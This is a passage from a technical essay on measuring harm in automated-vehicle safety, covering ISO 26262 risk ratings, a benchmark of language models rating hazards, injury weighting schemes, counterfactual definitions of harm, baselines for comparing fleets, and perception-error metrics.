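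Controllability is also doubtful when a driver is present but has little to do, as with the hands-off feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed. The 99% figure for C1 should come from trials with drivers who have been using such a feature for an hour and may have stopped watching the road.

### Language models as raters

Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects to test whether language models could do the rating. All involve the same malfunction, unwanted drive force, in different traffic situations. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, then rated 1,000 of the cases, once after seeing three solved examples and once with an added instruction to reason step by step.

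The main measure was macro-F1, which scores a model on each class separately and averages the scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Out of a maximum of 1, the best model reached 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the resulting ASIL. In the junction case above, a model rated severity and exposure correctly but output C3 instead of C1 for controllability, apparently because it did not account for the distance available for braking. This error raised the ASIL from B to D.

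A simple rule graded severity about as well as many of the models. It scored 0.444, higher than all nine models when they reasoned step by step and higher than three of the nine when they did not. The rule assigns S3 whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. Otherwise it uses the difference in speed: S3 from 30 km/h, S2 from 15 km/h, S1 for any smaller difference and S0 for none.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the models more likely to rate cases that needed ASIL A, B or C as QM, which is the most dangerous kind of error. The share of these cases rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Accuracy can hide this increase because QM cases are common in the data, so a model can gain accuracy by answering QM more often. One Qwen model's ASIL accuracy rose from 0.237 to 0.533 when it reasoned step by step.

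For now, the benchmark supports using language models to suggest hazards that a team has overlooked, with engineers assigning the classes. The engineers' 90% agreement shows that even trained people dispute some ratings. Newer models may do better, and results for one malfunction may not apply to others.

### Adding up unlike injuries

Analysts use weights to judge whether one death is worse than 100 minor injuries, which severity classes cannot show. The British railway body RSSB publishes a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries, in which one death equals 8 "specified" injuries to staff, 40 injuries that send a passenger straight to hospital, or 1,000 other physical injuries. RSSB can use these weights to compare derailments, which are rare but can kill many people, with trips and falls in stations, which are common and usually minor. The measure also counts each case of shock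 without physical injury, usually as 1/1,000 of a death.

The RSSB categories can give the same injury oddly different weights. A rail worker who breaks a leg on duty has a specified injury, which counts as 1/8 of a death. A passenger who breaks a leg and leaves in an ambulance counts as 1/40. If the passenger goes home and sees a doctor the next day, the same fracture counts as 1/1,000. RSSB's older weights, from 1995, treated a major injury as 1/10 of a death for both staff and passengers. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* gives a simpler measure that counts a serious injury as 0.1 deaths and leaves out minor injuries.

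Health agencies often use disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs:

DALYs = years of life lost + (disability weight × years lived with the disability).

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a broken leg that takes half a year to heal had a weight of 0.05 (an invented figure), it would count as 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 DALYs. The death of a 30-year-old with 50 years left to live counts as 50 DALYs, as much as 2,000 broken legs, but the death of a 75-year-old with 12 years left counts as only 12, or 480 broken legs. A detector that tends to miss old people would therefore look better in DALYs than one that misses children equally often. RSSB's measure counts the two deaths equally. Analysts disagree about which measure is fairer, and a report that uses DALYs should at least also give the number of deaths.

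Governments often express the weights in money. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current American figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. In 2012 the figure was $9.1 million.

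FMCSA, the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of the $14.2 million used for a death. Its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) gives 0.003 for a minor injury (MAIS 1), 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. A minor injury therefore comes to $42,600, with medical bills, lost work and other economic costs added separately. Injuries in a single ISO 26262 class can have very different weights, since a typical S1 event may cause either a minor injury or a moderate one, which counts almost 16 times as much.

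Measuring severity in money also lets analysts count outcomes other than injuries. FMCSA puts the average cost of a truck or bus crash without injuries at $49,261, including property damage and congestion. An analyst could price the blocked streets of San Francisco in the same way, although a price for congestion would not include the harm to people waiting for a delayed fire engine.

Official weights for injuries relative to deaths vary widely. Wijnen, Weijermars and colleagues (2019), in *An analysis of official road crash cost estimates in European countries*, compared 31 countries and found that the value of a slight injury ranged from 0.03% to 4.2% of the value of a death. For serious injuries the range was 2.5% to 34%, though about three-quarters of the countries fell between 10% and 20%. Some of the variation comes from different definitions of an injury and from unreported injuries,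 which also distort crash comparisons. There is also little evidence on what people would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury. Only Belgium, Sweden and the United Kingdom had studied this for road crashes, and most other countries borrowed those results or used a standard percentage.

### Two detectors and the weight that reverses their order

Suppose engineers can choose between two detectors and know exactly how much harm each would cause per billion kilometres. Detector A would cause 1 death and 100 minor injuries, and detector B would cause 2 deaths and 10 minor injuries. An analyst who counts everyone hurt or killed gets 101 for A and 12 for B and so prefers B, while an analyst who counts only deaths prefers A.

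Let w be the weight of a minor injury as a fraction of a death. The totals are 1 + 100w for A and 2 + 10w for B, which are equal at w = 1/90, or about 0.011. A is better below that weight, and B is better above it. The table applies several official weights, including the British road values in Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which are £20,892 for a slight injury and £2,411,659 for a death.

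| Weight used for a minor injury | w | Total for A | Total for B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rail, minor injuries left out | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | A |
| British rail, "non-severe" | 0.001 | 1.10 | 2.01 | A |
| US road, minor (MAIS 1) | 0.003 | 1.30 | 2.03 | A |
| British road, slight | 0.0087 | 1.87 | 2.09 | A |
| Break-even | 0.0111 | 2.11 | 2.11 | Equal |
| British rail, passenger taken to hospital | 0.025 | 3.50 | 2.25 | B |
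| Highest European road value, slight | 0.042 | 5.20 | 2.42 | B |
| US road, moderate (MAIS 2) | 0.047 | 5.70 | 2.47 | B |

The first row has the same effect as a severity threshold set just above minor injuries. A threshold is an extreme kind of weighting, in which every harm below the threshold has a weight of zero.

A is the better choice under most official weights for truly minor injuries, though the British road value is close to break-even. The definition of "minor" may matter more than the choice of country. *Value of a statistical injury*, a set of European values for aviation, groups MAIS 1 and MAIS 2 together as slight injuries but values them at €12,900 and €189,200, against €4.3 million for a death. These are 0.3% and 4.4% of the value of a death, one below the break-even point and the other above it. With the American weights, B becomes the better choice once more than about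 18% of the "minor" injuries are really moderate, assuming the same share for both detectors. An engineer could check that share in the medical records without having to settle the value of a life.

The aviation table rounds the MAIS 1 share to a whole percentage, 0%, so an analyst who used that percentage instead of the amount in euros would give the 100 injuries a weight of zero.

An analyst can avoid much of the argument by reporting the number of injuries at each level and the weight at which the detectors' ranking reverses. A city that accepts A then knows that it is treating 90 minor injuries as less bad than one death. If one detector caused fewer deaths and fewer minor injuries, the ranking would not reverse and the analyst would not need to choose a weight.

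### Ranks treated as quantities

Many safety teams use a risk matrix instead of weights. The matrix is a grid with frequency classes on one side and severity classes on the other. Teams often number both from 1 to 5, multiply the two numbers and require action above a certain score. Multiplying treats severity rank 4 as twice as bad as rank 2, but the ranks only establish that it is worse.

Suppose that each frequency class covers rates ten times higher than the one below, that severity 1 is a minor injury and that severity 5 is a death. A hazard that kills one person per billion kilometres might score 1 × 5 = 5. A hazard that causes 10,000 minor injuries over the same distance is four frequency classes higher, so it would also score 5 × 1 = 5. But with FMCSA's weight, which counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, the second hazard is 30 times as harmful.

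Using ranks as weights can also reverse the order of the two detectors. If an analyst uses the AIS grades, with 1 for a minor injury and 6 for a death, A scores 106 and B scores 22. B looks far better because a death has only six times the weight of a minor injury.

A team can also lower its scores by splitting hazards. Say "fails to brake for a pedestrian" is one class above the action line. If the team divides it into ten equally likely hazards by weather and time of day, each is a tenth as frequent and drops a class. None of the ten then requires action, although the vehicle has not changed. The ISO 26262 rating has the same weakness. With S3 and C3, a pedestrian crossing the road at E4 gives ASIL D, but a pedestrian crossing in fog beside a parked van might be E1, which gives ASIL A. The standard warns analysts against describing situations so narrowly that the ASIL falls.

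Adding ranks works when each step on every scale multiplies the harm by about the same factor, because it is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, just as adding logarithms is. The ISO 26262 scales come fairly close to this. The steps between the upper exposure and controllability classes are roughly tenfold. For severity, FMCSA's weights rise about sixfold from a moderate injury (the top of S1) to a severe one (the top of S2), and then about fourfold to a death. Designers of a new matrix should choose the steps deliberately and record the factor.

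Some researchers have looked for measures of severity that need only a ranking. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that people can often agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but not on how much worse. Their metric, AIH, compares categories of harm in a database of AI incidents. They rank the affected groups, plot the cumulative share of incidents against rank, and measure the area under the curve. Their example ranks nine groups, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73 each.

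The metric ranks victims rather than injuries, so a death and a bruise count the same if the victims belong to the same group. It also depends heavily on the order of the groups. Vei and colleagues found that the ranking of the categories stayed stable under small changes in that order, but the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 across all possible orders.

A more basic problem is that the area under the curve works out as

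AIH = (average rank − ½) / M.

An average of ranks treats the steps between ranks as equal, an assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. The metric is also an average per incident, so it would stay the same if every kind of incident became a hundred times as common. If an analyst applied it to the detectors, with the six AIS grades as ranks, A would score 0.09 and B 0.22. A would look better because its many minor injuries pull the average down, and another thousand minor injuries would make it look even better.

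An analyst can compare the detectors using only the order of severity by counting, for each grade, the harms that are at least that bad. If one detector's count is no higher than the other's at any grade, and is lower at some grade, that detector is better under any weights that rise with severity. A has 1 death and B has 2, but A has 101 harms in total and B has 12, so neither detector is better by this test. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how many minor injuries are as bad as a death.

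## Choosing what the harm is measured against

Vehicles using Detector A are involved in one death per billion kilometres. This rate does not show whether the detector caused the deaths, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a man runs out four metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h, the vehicle cannot stop in time whichever detector it has. If he steps out forty metres ahead and the detector misses him, a better detector or an attentive human driver would probably have saved him.

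To tell them apart, an analyst has to choose a baseline and estimate what would have happened under it. Nobody can observe this, because the same man cannot step out in front of two vehicles at once. Two groups of researchers have proposed formulas for the comparison. They disagree about a simple medical example, and their disagreement affects driving too.

### Harm compared with a default action

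The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula. Because "without it" can mean many things, the formula compares the action with a specific default action, such as giving a placebo or following the usual clinical guidelines.

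Let a be the action, a₀ the default action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The utility U is a number for how good the result is for the person affected. Then

harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here y* is an outcome that the default action could have produced, and P(y* | a, x, y) is its probability given everything known about the case, including what actually happened. The sum runs over all such outcomes. The "max" sets the harm to zero wherever the default would have been no better.

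Suppose a vehicle breaks a woman's leg, and an analyst assigns a utility of 1 to being unhurt, 0.7 to a broken leg and 0 to death. The analyst estimates that under the default she had a 60% chance of escaping unhurt, a 30% chance of a broken leg and a 10% chance of dying. The harm is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18. The benefit uses the same formula with the subtraction reversed, which gives 0.1 × (0.7 − 0) = 0.07.

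Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit of an action before anyone takes it. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a] − E[U | a₀] = E[benefit] − E[harm].

In any single case, the change in utility is a benefit if it is positive and a harm if it is negative, so the average change is the average benefit minus the average harm. A system designed to maximise expected utility will therefore increase harm by any amount if doing so increases benefit by slightly more.

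Expected harm is a gross measure that counts everyone who ends up worse off than under the default. Net harm subtracts the benefits to other people, so two systems with the same net harm can differ greatly in gross harm. To make a system avoid gross harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the system should be. With λ = 1, each extra unit of harm must come with at least two units of benefit.

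### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In the main example used by Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

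The model explains the outcomes by three independent hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover without help, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. Patients on Treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust (0.4 × 0.5 = 20%), and these patients would also have died untreated. On Treatment 2, the allergic patients die. Half of them are robust and would have lived untreated, so the treatment kills 10% of all patients (0.2 × 0.5) when they would otherwise have lived.

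| Out of 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Die but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0 | 100 |
| Recover but would have died untreated (benefit) | 300 | 400 |
| Benefit minus harm | 300 | 300 |

A clinical trial would show only the first row and the recovery rate of untreated patients. The 10% comes from assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, Treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients, and if none were, it would harm nobody. The recovery rates would be the same in all three cases.

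When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm. The share of patients harmed by a treatment cannot exceed the share who would recover untreated or the share who die when treated, whichever is smaller. These shares are 50% and 20% for both treatments, so the bound is 20% for each and no longer distinguishes them. To tell the treatments apart, doctors have to know something about how they kill or fail, such as that Treatment 1 never makes the disease worse.

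### Drug doses and a small amount of harm

Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. They defined utility as the improvement in a patient's symptom score and the default as no drug, so the drug harmed a patient if their symptoms would have improved more without it.

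The average improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with a 0.2% smaller average improvement halved the expected harm, and one with a 2% smaller improvement cut it by 90%. Near 19.3 mg, a slightly higher dose hardly changes the average improvement but makes individual responses more varied, so more patients end up worse off.

The 90% is a share of a small quantity. With the model's published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why λ had to be so large to change the dose much. The calculation also leaves out side effects, which a prescriber would count. As with the two treatments, the harm depends on an assumption about how the same patient would fare with and without the drug.

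### Harmful choices after a change in the data

Adjusting the training objective can avoid this problem in some settings, but not in all of them. For example, scoring a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1 would work as long as Treatment 2 remained the more harmful one. Richens and colleagues prove that no "factual" objective, meaning one that scores only the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, works everywhere. Ordinary losses and rewards are all factual in this sense.

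For any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which the objective favours a needlessly harmful action. "Needlessly" means that another action would have at least the same expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining on data from the changed environment does not help. (The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that outcomes matter enough for none of the three to be best regardless of its result.)

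Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both use drugs P and Q, which have equal recovery rates, and the two hospitals' records are statistically identical. At the first hospital, most of the patients who die on P would have recovered untreated, while at the second, most of them would have died anyway. Q's harm falls between these two levels at both hospitals, so P is more harmful than Q at the first and less harmful at the second. Any objective computed from the records ranks the drugs the same way at both hospitals, so it is wrong about which drug is more harmful at one of them.

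The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues give an example with the drug doses. Penalising variation in patients' responses normally leads to a lower and less harmful dose. But in a hypothetical population whose symptoms vary widely without the drug and less with it, the penalty leads to a dose that causes more harm and improves symptoms less on average than the dose with the largest average improvement.

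Richens and colleagues propose an objective that includes counterfactual harm. The theorem does not apply to such an objective, but computing the harm requires a causal model, and outcome data alone cannot confirm that the model is right. They acknowledge that a system using a wrong model could still do harm.

### Harm as causing less than a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, d. This is the level of wellbeing that it is reasonable to expect for the person in the circumstances. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome below that level. If o is the actual outcome and o′ is the outcome in a contrasting case where someone acts differently, the harm is

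harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

provided that the action, rather than the alternative, caused o rather than o′. The analyst repeats this for every alternative action and takes the largest result. If the action did not cause the outcome, the harm is zero.

The "min" keeps the baseline for harm from exceeding either what was reasonable to expect or what was possible. In one of their examples, a customer eats a $100 meal where people usually tip 20%, but she has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is $4, not $19. If she instead has $30 and leaves $20, there is no harm, even though she could have left more.

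Under the usual "but-for" test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a robotaxi kills a pedestrian one second before a speeding lorry would have killed him. He would have died without the robotaxi, so under the but-for test the robotaxi did not cause his death. Beckers and colleagues instead use a definition by Halpern that lets the analyst keep some facts as they actually were while changing the action. If the analyst keeps the fact that the lorry did not kill him and removes the robotaxi, the pedestrian lives, so under this definition the robotaxi caused his death.

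The default utility for the two treatments is set to that of a cured patient, because such effective treatments exist. The share of patients harmed is then the share whose death the treatment causes.

Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die of the disease. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, so choosing Treatment 1 caused the deaths of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, and holding any other fact fixed does not change this.

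Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. These include the same 4% of all patients who would have died under any option, because they are allergic, resistant and not robust. The drug kills them before the disease can. If the analyst holds fixed that the disease did not kill them, they would have lived without the drug, so Treatment 2 caused all of its deaths and the harm is 20%.

The next table adds the option of treating nobody, calculated from the same assumptions, and a version that uses the but-for test to compare all the options.

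| Patients harmed out of 1,000 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| But-for test, compared with every alternative | 460 | 160 | 160 |
| Halpern's test and a default of being cured (Beckers and colleagues) | 460 | 160 | 200 |

The middle row shows that the difference between 16% and 20% comes entirely from the rule about waiting causes. Without that rule, the two treatments would be equally harmful.

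### The dispute between the two definitions

Beckers and colleagues have three objections to the definition by Richens and colleagues, one of which is that it relies on the but-for test. Richens and colleagues can deal with the case of the robotaxi and the lorry by leaving out effects that pass through someone else's actions, here the robotaxi's effect on what the lorry does. Beckers and colleagues reply that no principled rule determines which effects to leave out, so an analyst could choose the exclusions that give the desired answer.

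Richens and colleagues respond that Halpern's test finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer does not swim out to save a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier as a result. If the officer had tried, a different, enemy sniper would have shot the soldier, so he would have died either way. But the test lets an analyst hold fixed that this enemy sniper never fired. On that assumption, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as harm.

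Another objection is that Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, rather than comparing all three options. Treatment 1 therefore harms nobody, although 16% of patients die on it but would have lived on Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues answer that medicine normally calls such a drug less beneficial for those patients, not harmful to them. Measuring every patient against their own best treatment would also require a doctor to know about hidden allergies in advance.

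The remaining objection is to using no treatment as the default, because a hospital that treats nobody then harms nobody, and on harm alone would be preferable to one that gives everyone Treatment 2. However, Richens and colleagues do not minimise harm alone. With their penalty, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so no treatment is better only if λ is above 3. At λ = 100, the value from the dose calculation, an analyst would reject a treatment that saves a net 300 lives per 1,000 patients. The objection is therefore strong against high values of λ, but not against the definition of harm.

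Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add that a default action can never count as harmful. If the default is to follow the guidelines, and a doctor who follows them gives a patient a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction, the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that this zero means only that the action is no worse than itself. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, the analyst should compare it with no drug. The reply is correct, but a car maker could still abuse the choice of default by choosing its own approved software, which would then have zero calculated harm however many people it injured.

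A default action seems more practical for estimating the harm of a whole fleet, because the analyst names one alternative and computes one difference. According to a proof by Beckers and colleagues, the time needed to compute their measure probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, although they expect most real models to be small. Their causal test is useful for investigating a single crash, where it helps avoid excusing a vehicle because something else would have hit the victim anyway.

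### Adding up harm over many people

Suppose n people each risk suffering one unit of harm, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The simplest total is the sum of those probabilities, which is the expected number of units. Beckers and colleagues criticise this total because it doesn't show who bears the harm.

Suppose a city has 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 use wheelchairs, and is choosing between two pedestrian detectors. The first would lead to 20 injuries a year, spread evenly across all pedestrians. The second would lead to 18, 12 of them to wheelchair users. The second has the lower total, but a wheelchair user's yearly risk would be 1.2% with it, sixty times the 0.02% with the first.

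Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β, the analyst adds a penalty, α, to the total. With β = 0.005 and α = 5, the uneven detector's total rises from 18 to 23 and the even one becomes preferable. With α = 1, the total rises only to 19 and the uneven detector remains preferable. The penalty is also the same whether wheelchair users suffer 12 injuries or 120, and it does not cover groups missing from the list. An analyst should therefore publish the injury rate for each group alongside any single total.

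Another proposal is probability weighting, which Beckers and colleagues take from work by Heidari and others. It replaces each probability p with a weight w(p), chosen to reflect how people react to risks. For example, one policy might be certain to harm a particular person, while another gives each of 1,000 people a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same harm. The expected harm is the same, but people tend to find it worse to single out a victim.

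Whether weighting captures this depends on the shape of the weighting function w. If w(0.001) is 0.0002, the spread-out policy totals 0.2 and looks better than singling someone out. But people often overweight small probabilities, as Heidari and others assume. If w(0.001) is 0.003, the spread-out policy totals 3 and looks worse. Weighting therefore can't replace examining how a policy affects particular groups.

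Beckers and colleagues give a driving example with invented figures. A driverless car has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per trip of a fatal crash at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm of driving at the limit is about 1,000,001 × 1/2,000,000 = 0.5, because slowing down would prevent half of the fatal crashes. The expected harm of driving slowly is about 0.1, from the lost time. Most people in the example still prefer the faster car.

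Weighting can reproduce this preference. If people treat a 1 in 2,000,000 chance as zero, the weighted harm of the faster car is 0 and that of the slower car is still 0.1. This may describe the buyers well, but it is a poor basis for a safety analysis, because over ten billion trips the slower cars would prevent about 5,000 deaths that the weighted total leaves out.

A small probability can also seem larger when the danger is new. Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gigerenzer, who observed that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, which led to more deaths overall. People might similarly ignore the familiar risk of human drivers and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of driverless cars. An analyst can use weighted harm to predict such reactions, but should use unweighted probabilities to estimate how many people a system will hurt.

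### Baselines for driving

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a crash in which the people involved dispute the baseline. An automated car on a motorway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its design allows a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it does not alert Bob, the driver, and steers into the safety fence instead. Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been if the car had hit the stationary one. He says he could have steered around the stationary car if his own car had alerted him.

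Beckers and colleagues give a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car. If the default is to do nothing, the formula by Richens and colleagues says that steering into the fence causes no harm and has a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, the result depends on his skill. If he would have avoided both the car and the fence with probability p, and otherwise would have hit the car, the expected harm of steering into the fence is 0.5p and the expected benefit is 0.5(1 − p). The expected harm is greater than the expected benefit only if p is above 0.5.

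With Halpern's test and a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob even compared with doing nothing, because an analyst can hold fixed that he never hit the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The manufacturer can then deny that it did Bob strict harm, but Bob can still claim that it did by choosing a different alternative. *Quantifying Harm* drops this condition because it rarely matters. It could matter often in automated driving, where an emergency manoeuvre usually replaces a bad crash with a milder one.

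Outside such emergencies, the usual baselines are the average driver, a careful and competent driver, and the previous version of the software. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful and competent driver, the standard in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, is sober, alert and attentive, and slows down where someone might step into the road.

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of the city vehicle, which is travelling at 40 km/h. The vehicle's new software takes 0.8 seconds to detect her. The vehicle covers 8.9 metres in that time, brakes at 7 m/s² over the remaining 6.1 metres, and hits her at 22 km/h. The table compares this outcome with the outcome under each baseline, assuming the same braking and a one-second reaction time for human drivers. The utility is 1 if the woman is unhurt, 0.7 if a vehicle hits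 her at 22 km/h, and 0.4 if it hits her at 30 km/h.

| Baseline | What would have happened | Result for the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, at 40 km/h | Hits her at 30 km/h | Benefit of 0.3 |
| Careful driver, slowed to 30 km/h by the van | Stops 1.7 metres short | Harm of 0.3 |
| Previous software, at 40 km/h, detects her in 0.3 seconds | Stops 2.8 metres short | Harm of 0.3 |

The woman has the same injury in every row. A default utility would not settle what to measure the harm against either, because the analyst still has to decide whether she could expect a utility of 0.4, as with an average driver, or 1, as with a careful driver.

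The choice of baseline can also determine whether a whole fleet is judged to reduce or increase harm. Suppose that on the same roads, average drivers injure 100 people per 100 million kilometres, the previous software 80, the new software 70 and careful drivers 60. Over that distance, the new software causes 30 fewer injuries than average drivers and 10 fewer than the previous version, but 10 more than careful drivers. (Real crash comparisons need matching roads and reporting rules.) A requirement for a "positive risk balance", meaning less harm overall than human drivers cause, is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which human drivers are the baseline.

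These fleet figures are all net. The update could reduce injuries by ten by preventing 25 and causing 15, including the woman's. With human drivers as the baseline, nobody can count the prevented and added injuries exactly, for the same reason that a trial cannot show how many patients a treatment harmed. If the software and human drivers tend to fail in different situations, most of the fleet's 70 injuries are gross harm, even though the total is lower than for average drivers.

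Comparing outcomes is easier with software than with patients, because engineers can run two versions on the same recorded scene. Richens and colleagues note that counterfactual outcomes can be measured directly in a simulation, since all the hidden conditions are known. An analyst can replay the fleet's recorded encounters with both versions and list every person whom only the new version hits. The list's accuracy depends on the simulation, particularly on how well it models a pedestrian's reaction to a vehicle that behaves differently.

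The right baseline depends on the decision. When a city considers whether to admit a fleet, the baseline is whatever the fleet would replace, which may be average drivers or, for some passengers, a bus. When an engineer decides whether to release an update, it is the previous version. When an investigator asks whether the vehicle should have avoided a crash, a careful and competent driver is a more suitable baseline than an average one, because other people's bad driving does little to excuse the crash.

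An analyst could also use two baselines at once. Beckers and colleagues allow separate default utilities for harm and benefit, with a neutral range between them. Extending their proposal to fleets might mean reporting harm if a fleet does worse than average drivers, benefit if it does better than careful ones, and neither if it is in between. The new software, at 70 injuries, would be in the neutral range.

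If each update is compared only with the previous version, small increases in harm can add up without any comparison failing. For example, if a developer accepts each update as long as its injury rate is no more than 5% higher than the last version's, ten updates could raise the rate by 63%. A fixed baseline, such as the first approved version or a human standard, would reveal the increase.

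## Tracing a component's error to an injury

Comparing two versions of a vehicle's software can show which one injures more people, but the test needs a complete vehicle or a simulation of one. Engineers who train a detector often have only labelled pictures, and they score the detector by how many objects it finds. To estimate harm from that score, an analyst has to trace how a missed object affects the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

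### Why detection scores do not measure harm

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The detector gives each box it predicts a confidence value, and engineers set the minimum value for a box to count as a detection. Lowering that minimum usually raises recall and reduces precision. Mean average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over the range of recall for each class of object, then averaging over the classes.

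These scores, like the training loss and plain accuracy, do not account for how far away an object is or whether it is in the vehicle's path. Suppose the city vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h towards a stopped car, and can brake at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the car is 200 m away, the vehicle has about 17 seconds before it must react, enough to take about 340 pictures. If the car is 20 m away, it has 0.7 seconds, enough for 14 pictures. Missing the car in one picture lowers recall by the same amount in both cases.

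Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. If a missed object moves at a steady speed, the vehicle closes on it at speed v, the distance is R and the delay before braking is t, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)).

For the stopped car, the required deceleration is 0.3 m/s² at 200 m, which passengers would barely notice. It rises to 3.7 m/s² at 20 m and 7.1 m/s² at 12 m. The score for a missed object is the highest required deceleration while the detector misses it. The score for a phantom object is the average required deceleration multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed lost for no reason. In one recording, a phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the vehicle for 19 seconds and scored 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

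On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, but most of the errors that lower a detector's ordinary scores would apparently have required little or no evasive action.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) adjusts precision and recall by weighting each object according to how critical it is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines several measurements into one score from 0 to 1, and labels scores up to 0.2 as a high risk of fatality. That label is hard to interpret, because users can choose the score's weights and the score doesn't include a probability of death. The score may rank two detectors correctly, but it can't be used to estimate how many injuries either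 would cause.

Even the number of misses depends on the tester's definitions. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that a tester may reasonably ignore a single missed frame if it can't affect driving. A tester may also timestamp each detection with the time the sensor recorded the data. This leaves out the detector's computing time, and a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 1.1 m in every tenth of a second of it.

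Scores based on effort are better than recall for finding dangerous errors in a large set of recordings, but they don't give the probability of a crash. Kaul and colleagues say that their score cannot replace tests of the complete driving system.

### Output insufficiencies in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's guidance on AI components in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), treats a detector's errors as possible causes of unsafe behaviour by the whole vehicle. The causes it covers are output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An output insufficiency is, roughly, an output that is not good enough for safety even though nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a car in low sun.

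ISO also proposes a causal model of where insufficiencies come from. Engineers use it to derive safety requirements and ways of reducing risk. Some of these requirements limit how often output insufficiencies may occur. Abbaspour and colleagues list sources for deriving them, including the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs and any insufficiencies found in operation.

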